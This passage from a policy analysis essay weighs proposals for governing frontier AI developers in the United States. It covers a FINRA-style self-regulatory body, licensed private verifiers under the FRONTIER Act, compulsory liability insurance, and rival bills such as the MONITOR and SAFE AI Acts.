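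The threat works only if the supervisor is willing to carry it out, and under the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss a supervisor who disagrees. Thomas therefore relies on the SRO's board for independence. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

That would help to preserve existing rules. Under Thomas's plan, a supervisor that wanted to weaken one would have to give reasons, hear public comments and defend the change in court. But no new rule could take effect without the supervisor's approval, so a president who disliked regulation could have the supervisor reject whatever the board proposed. AI rules need frequent updates, and if the board couldn't make them, its rules would soon fail to address new dangers.

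Recent events at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that Thomas would turn into the supervisor, support this worry. Its director resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic, according to Kahn.

Protecting the board from the president also creates a legal risk. Morgan argues that people who exercise significant federal power through a body like FINRA should be properly appointed officers. That argument is stronger the more power the AI board has and the less any official can control it.

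### Why developers are harder to police than brokers

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion, or roughly $400,000 per firm. An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, and Thomas assumes each of its engineers would cost about $1 million a year. If the body cost $500 million a year, the average member would pay about $42 million, and losing one large contributor could force it to dismiss staff.

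Thomas's remedy is to charge computing suppliers, which would pass the cost on to their customers. A charge of 0.2 percent on $250 billion of computing would raise the same $500 million, and no single developer could threaten to withhold the money. The law would have to count the computing that companies such as Google supply to themselves, or the largest developers would pay least.

With so few members, a single rule could cost one of them billions of dollars and a competitor almost nothing. Thomas thinks this will help enforcement, because some member will always gain when a particular rule is enforced against its rivals. It might, but developers that expect to be inspected themselves may prefer to inspect each other leniently, as accounting firms did when they reviewed one another's audits. Google also owns part of Anthropic, which gives it less reason to want Anthropic's models suspended.

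Thomas argues more convincingly that a supervisor, journalists and the public can watch a dozen AI companies much more closely than the SEC can watch thousands of brokers. The SEC struggles to keep track of them all, and a fraudster such as Bernie Madoff could hide among them.

Punishing frontier AI companies would be harder than punishing small brokerages. When FINRA expels a small brokerage, its customers can move to another and few other people notice. Suspending a leading AI model could disrupt thousands of businesses and appear to help China. In July, after the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivaled the best American ones, Sacks complained that America was "tying itself in knots", partly through demands for government approval of models. The government will sometimes halt a national champion's product anyway, as it did with its June restrictions on Anthropic, though it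 lifted them within weeks.

Thomas seems to have become more cautious about who should impose the harshest penalties. His April proposal would have let the SRO suspend a model and, in extreme cases, bar a company from operating. By July, he had left suspensions and large fines mainly to the supervisor. This fits better with the Alpine ruling, which required SEC review before FINRA could expel a firm. It would also keep the state in charge of the penalties developers fear most.

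Unlike FINRA, an AI body would have to judge a product before its release, which is closer to what the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. FINRA can order a broker to repay a customer, but nobody can compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic. FINRA's experience of catching dishonest brokers is therefore little evidence of whether a similar body could judge a new model in 30 days. A review just before release would also not cover a model's earlier use inside the company. Of the three plans, only Thomas's explicitly requires tests for internal models.

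### Models from abroad and models anyone can download

A foreign developer has little reason to join an American SRO, and Congress is unlikely to let a Chinese company vote on the SRO's rules. Thomas would instead regulate the American businesses that offer foreign models. A cloud company could not host a foreign model until the SRO had certified the version that Americans would use.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are harder to supervise because there may be nobody in charge of the copies. Thomas would make the American company that deploys such a model responsible for it. The supervisor would test popular models at public expense and keep a register of those that passed. A company using one would have to attest that it had not retrained the model to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous.

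A hospital or bank would probably obey these rules, but someone planning an attack would download the model and ignore the register. Thomas accepts that the scheme would cover businesses better than individuals, but argues that businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk. That seems right for accidents and careless security, but not for deliberate attacks, which are among the main dangers the SRO would exist to prevent.

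Hassabis proposes testing frontier models from every country, including open ones, but doesn't explain what would happen if the maker of an open model refused. In July he told Axios that, within 18 months, open-source models beyond any government's control could have dangerous biological and nuclear capabilities. If he is right, an American SRO could make the best American models safer and allow more time to build other defenses, but people could still get those capabilities from open models.

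In the longer term, Google proposes reciprocity, with countries accepting each other's test results. Foreign companies may also adopt American standards voluntarily if the American market is valuable enough. Kahn points out that neither approach would cover a model that a government builds for its own military, because nobody needs permission to sell it.

### When competitors agree to slow down

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree on how much they will produce or when. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development.

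Public statements may be weak evidence of an agreement. A standards body would leave much better evidence, because its members would meet, vote and record their decisions. A shared test for dangerous biological knowledge should be fairly easy to defend, since each company could still release a model as soon as it passed. The coordinated slowdown in Hassabis's plan would be much riskier, because its purpose would be to make competitors produce less for a while.

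Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. A government promise not to sue would not prevent customers from suing.

FINRA avoids this problem because Congress created the framework in which brokers agree on rules. Until Congress does the same for AI, Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilizing industry, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability. The government could then buy AI only from companies that followed the standards. This arrangement could be set up quickly, but it would make the body even more dependent on the president, and a developer could still leave if it was willing to lose government business.

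### Would an ordinary agency do better?

Amodei prefers an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models. Thomas admits that Congress could, in theory, give such an agency all the advantages of an SRO by funding it through industry fees, letting it pay market salaries and exempting it from slow rule-making procedures. But Thomas objects that Congress has never given a regulator all of these advantages together, while it has repeatedly created SROs that have them.

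Others want private standards but not an SRO that developers help govern. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) calls for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a White House-controlled regulator. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* is more favorable to self-regulation but still describes government participation as necessary for safety and public trust.

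Another possible model is the PCAOB, the nonprofit that inspects company auditors. The accounting firms it oversees neither choose its board nor control its funding. A similar body for AI could hire expensive engineers and borrow specialists from developers without giving developers a vote.

An AI board appointed by a federal agency would be exposed to influence from the White House, which Thomas wants to avoid. Thomas's board would be safer from the president but more exposed to the companies. Developers have billions of dollars at stake in almost every decision the board would make, whoever is president, so their influence seems the more constant danger.

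## Licensed verifiers and compulsory insurance for AI developers

A FINRA-style body would give the whole industry one set of rules and one inspector. Under other proposals, the government would license several private verifiers, which would compete for developers' business. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls this arrangement "regulatory markets".

In Hadfield's version, as AI Frontiers describes it, the state sets safety outcomes and licenses private regulators, and developers must buy oversight from one of them. Suppose the state decides that no model may give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. One regulator might pay biologists to try to get that help from a model, while another might study samples of real conversations. The state doesn't choose the method, but it can revoke a regulator's license if models that regulator approved turn out to give such help.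 Ball's private governance is similar, except that joining is voluntary. Fathom, a nonprofit, has turned Ball's design into model legislation.

Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes", according to a statement in Capitol Releases. Holding them accountable is hard when the outcome is a rare catastrophe. If a careless verifier oversees three developers, each with a 3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, there is a 63 percent chance that no catastrophe occurs for five years. The verifier's record would then look as good as a careful competitor's. The state would have to judge verifiers by more frequent events, such as stolen models and failed safeguards, or repeat some of their tests, and it would need its own experts to do either.

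### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the fullest attempt to write this idea into federal law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

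| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish a safety framework; hire an auditor each year to check compliance with it |
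| Very large | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier |

A developer has to meet both the revenue and spending thresholds to reach a higher tier, so a laboratory that was funded by investors and sold almost nothing would never need a verifier, even if it spent $30 billion. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which looks like a mistake because training keeps getting more efficient.

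The annual auditor would check whether a developer had followed its own framework, while the verifier would have to judge whether the framework and the safeguards were good enough, a judgment Responsible Care's auditors never had to make.

Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A model with $50 billion in expected benefits and a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pass, because the expected harm is $10 billion. Honest verifiers could easily disagree about both the benefits and the risk, and a developer could look for a verifier who estimates the benefits generously. The people exposed to the danger may also receive few of those benefits.

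Each verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, far more than most outside assessors get under their current contracts. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would address any faults, and the verifier would have another seven days to judge whether that was enough. The developer would also have to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

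The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. This is similar to the re-checks that have the best record of keeping auditors honest, although the bill does not require a different verifier to carry out the extra assessment.

### Fines, emergency orders and lost licenses

A developer that failed to hire a verifier, denied it access or skipped a report could pay up to $1 million per violation per day. At that rate, fines recovered only 5 percent of the gain in the early-release example. The fines do not apply to a developer that reads the verifier's advice, reports that it disagrees and does not follow it. That developer might pay a fine if it had broken its own published framework, but otherwise it would mainly risk embarrassment. The bill calls for regulations on when corrective action is compulsory, but it is unclear whether they would bind developers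 or only verifiers.

The bill is much tougher on immediate danger. A verifier that found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only on a new finding. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and doing so willfully would be a crime. The developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

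Because the private body only reports the danger and a public official stops the model, this avoids the constitutional problem FINRA had with Alpine. But the 72 hours begin when the verifier reaches its conclusion, so a verifier afraid of losing its client could delay by continuing to study the evidence. A danger that was serious but not imminent would not justify an order.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's license on finding that models it had verified lacked adequate safeguards. A verifier that had warned of the problem could keep its license. Suppose a verifier reports in March that a model's filter for questions about biological weapons is weak, and recommends a repair that would work. The developer ignores the recommendation, and in June the Under Secretary finds the model inadequately controlled. The verifier would keep its license if the developer's inaction caused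 the failure and the verifier's own work was sound.

This gives verifiers a good reason to put their doubts in writing. Some may list every weakness they can think of, which would make the important warnings hard to find.

The threat of losing its license deters a verifier more when it has more clients. In the earlier example, a verifier expects to lose $12.5 million of a client's $25 million in fees if it reports a fault. If it has four such clients, losing its license would cost it $100 million, so hiding the fault pays only if the chance of revocation is below 12.5 percent. With one client, it would lose only $25 million, so hiding the fault pays at any chance below 50 percent. Because there are so few very large developers, a competitive market would probably leave most verifiers with one or two clients each, which would weaken the deterrent.

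A verifier would have little to lose besides its license. Victims of a catastrophe could sue it only for death or serious physical injury, and only if they could prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

The Under Secretary's office would also need enough expertise to notice a bad verifier. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that an earlier draft of the legislation authorized $100 million a year for three years and let the government pay technical experts above its usual scale. The July bill does neither and creates the office with little more than a definition.

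Verification would start slowly too. The licensing rules would be due 180 days after the bill became law, and developers would have a year from the first suitable verifier's license to hire one. Even if the office issued that license on the day its rules were due, a developer could wait until about 18 months after the bill became law to hire a verifier.

### What the revised version changes

Trahan published a summary of an updated bill on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. The clearest change is to the July version's limits on state law, which would have stopped states from imposing their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. Those limits were aimed at laws in California, New York and Illinois. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, presented them as a way to prevent a patchwork of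 state regulations.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised bill would not override stronger state laws. The bill keeps the private verifiers and the government's power to block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not signed on to it, though Trahan says they are still talking. One reason may be that the revised bill gives up a uniform national standard.

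The revision gives advocacy groups only part of what they wanted. In September, ARI (2026), which campaigns for AI regulation, wrote to Senate leaders with Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others. They asked for mandatory independent audits and protection for state laws, but also for binding standards written by the government. Meanwhile, Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the leaked text much weaker than the July bill and argued that it could make it legally harder than it is today to prevent a dangerous release.

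### A reward for certification or a duty to hire a verifier

States have mostly tried to encourage verification by offering developers legal protection. AI Frontiers reports that California's SB 813 would have shielded developers from tort liability if they met the standards of a private organization accredited by the state attorney general. The bill failed this session. In the spring, Connecticut enacted a pilot that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates will help a company in court but won't shield it completely. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea.

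Suppose a developer faces a 2 percent chance each year of losing a $1 billion lawsuit, for an expected cost of $20 million a year. Certification that fully shields it from liability is worth $20 million a year, and certification that halves its chance of losing is worth $10 million. If certification costs $15 million a year, the developer will pay for it only if it provides the full shield.

Connecticut's smaller reward does less damage when the verifier is wrong than a complete shield would. A complete shield would leave the victims with nothing and remove the developer's financial reason to take any precaution the certificate did not require. In Connecticut, the victims could still win in court. A developer there may also have a reason to choose a strict verifier, if judges and juries find its certificate more convincing. Under a complete shield, every valid certificate would give the same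 protection, so a developer would naturally choose the easiest verifier.

Another weakness of rewards is that a developer that expects to fail can choose not to apply, and nobody finds out why. A duty to hire a verifier, as in the FRONTIER Act, removes that choice and requires failures to be reported to the government. But a developer gains nothing from impressing a verifier it was forced to hire, so it will probably prefer the cheapest and least demanding one with a license.

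### Putting an insurer's money at risk

In both kinds of scheme, developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, as the plants in Gujarat once did. AI Frontiers instead proposes compulsory liability insurance, under which an insurer could lose its own capital if it underestimated the risk.

Suppose an insurer sells a developer $2 billion of cover for $30 million a year. It estimates a 1 percent chance each year of paying the full amount, so it expects claims of $20 million a year. Its inspector then discovers that the developer's security is weak and the real chance is 3 percent, which raises expected claims to $60 million a year. If the insurer keeps quiet to please its client, it loses an average of $30 million a year.

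The insurer will therefore want to raise the premium, perhaps by $40 million to $70 million, or insist on better security. If better security costs $15 million a year, the developer will pay for it rather than accept the higher premium, without anyone having to prove a breach or impose a fine. A verifier that reported the same weakness would gain only a better chance of keeping its license.

Developers would also choose and pay their insurers, and they could still look for a lenient one. But an insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay for its mistake. This gives it a reason to assess risks carefully, but only if it can pay the claims. An insurer with $500 million that sells $10 billion of cover can lose only what it owns, like the developers in Shavell's model. The state would therefore have to check insurers' finances as well as set the minimum amount of cover.

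Insurance and verification could also work together. Few insurers know how to examine a frontier model, so they would probably hire the same specialists that developers hire now. The verifier would then work for the insurer, which loses money when a report is too optimistic. This seems better than letting the developer hire the verifier.

### Where insurance fails

Insurers usually set premiums by looking at past claims. A car insurer has millions of accidents to study, but an AI insurer has no comparable record of catastrophes. If it watched five developers for three years and saw none, the annual risk for each could still be as high as 18 percent (at 95 percent confidence) or almost zero. The fair premium on a $2 billion policy would be between almost nothing and $360 million. Smaller incidents would provide more data, but they may be of little use for estimating the risk of the worst ones.

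An insurer could also face claims from several AI developers at once. One driver's crash does not make another driver's more likely, so a car insurer's claims hardly change from year to year. AI developers use similar training methods and safeguards, so a single flaw could affect them all. An insurer with five policies like the one above would collect $150 million a year and could owe $10 billion at once, equal to about 67 years of premiums. Insurers might respond by excluding such events. Many stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Congress agreed the next year to share the losses.

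The limit on the policy causes the most serious problem. Suppose the insurer pays at most $2 billion per accident. One precaution reduces the annual chance of a $2 billion accident by a tenth of a percentage point, and another does the same for a $1 trillion disaster. On average, each saves the insurer $2 million a year, so it has no more reason to demand the second than the first, even though the second saves society $1 billion a year. Compulsory insurance would probably make developers more careful about ordinary accidents but do much less to prevent the disasters that worry governments most.

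American nuclear law requires reactor operators to buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every operator contributes to a second layer of compensation, up to a cap. A similar rule for AI would give developers a reason to watch each other, as utilities do through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but victims or taxpayers would still bear losses above the cap.

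Insurance also relies on courts. If an attacker kills people with a weapon that an AI model helped to design, the insurer pays only if the victims can show that the developer is legally responsible. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls liability the hardest part of one proposed framework to pin down. Liability for severe harms is supposed to create consequences for breaching the framework's other obligations, but the framework states it only as a principle, and insurers cannot price it until it is defined.

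### Auditors by 31 December

The White House has moved faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that its Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. This set a date for the outside audits that developers had promised in the September accord.

The deadline will produce audits at least a year sooner than the FRONTIER Act could. But developers choose their own auditors, no agency licenses those auditors or can bar them from working, and the auditors don't have to risk any of their own money. A developer that missed the deadline might worry about its government contracts or a repeat of June's export controls, but neither threat would do much to stop a developer from hiring an undemanding auditor on time.

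### Bills that give the government more of the work

Hashim and colleagues compare the revised FRONTIER Act with two other bills that would give public officials a larger role. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

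| Bill | Who examines the developer or model | Government's power over a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Private verifiers | Can suspend it in an emergency | Overrides state rules on the same subjects |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Private verifiers | Can block it if dangerous | Leaves stronger ones in place |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | Must approve it before release | Leaves stronger ones in place |
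| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | Can block it if it is unacceptably dangerous | Leaves stronger ones in place |

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing a model, so a backlog at the regulator would keep the model off the market. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer could release a model while an overworked office was still reading the verifier's last report. The approval requirement would give developers a reason to lobby for a better-staffed regulator, but also for a quicker and less careful review. It would also make the private verifiers' work matter more, since officials short of time would be tempted to approve whatever a verifier had passed.

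The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government standards and have government evaluators test them both before a company used them internally and before release. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, which would give insurers a more clearly defined liability to cover. It is the only bill so far that would let the government limit how quickly a developer's models gain new capabilities. Officials could also require a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

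Public testing of this kind may be practical. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from nothing. Even at $1 million each, ten evaluators at each of five companies would cost $50 million a year, half of what the earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have authorized. The government would still have to find these evaluators and get permission to pay them that much.

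The SAFE AI Act seems designed to allow time for this. The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would not take effect for 18 months.
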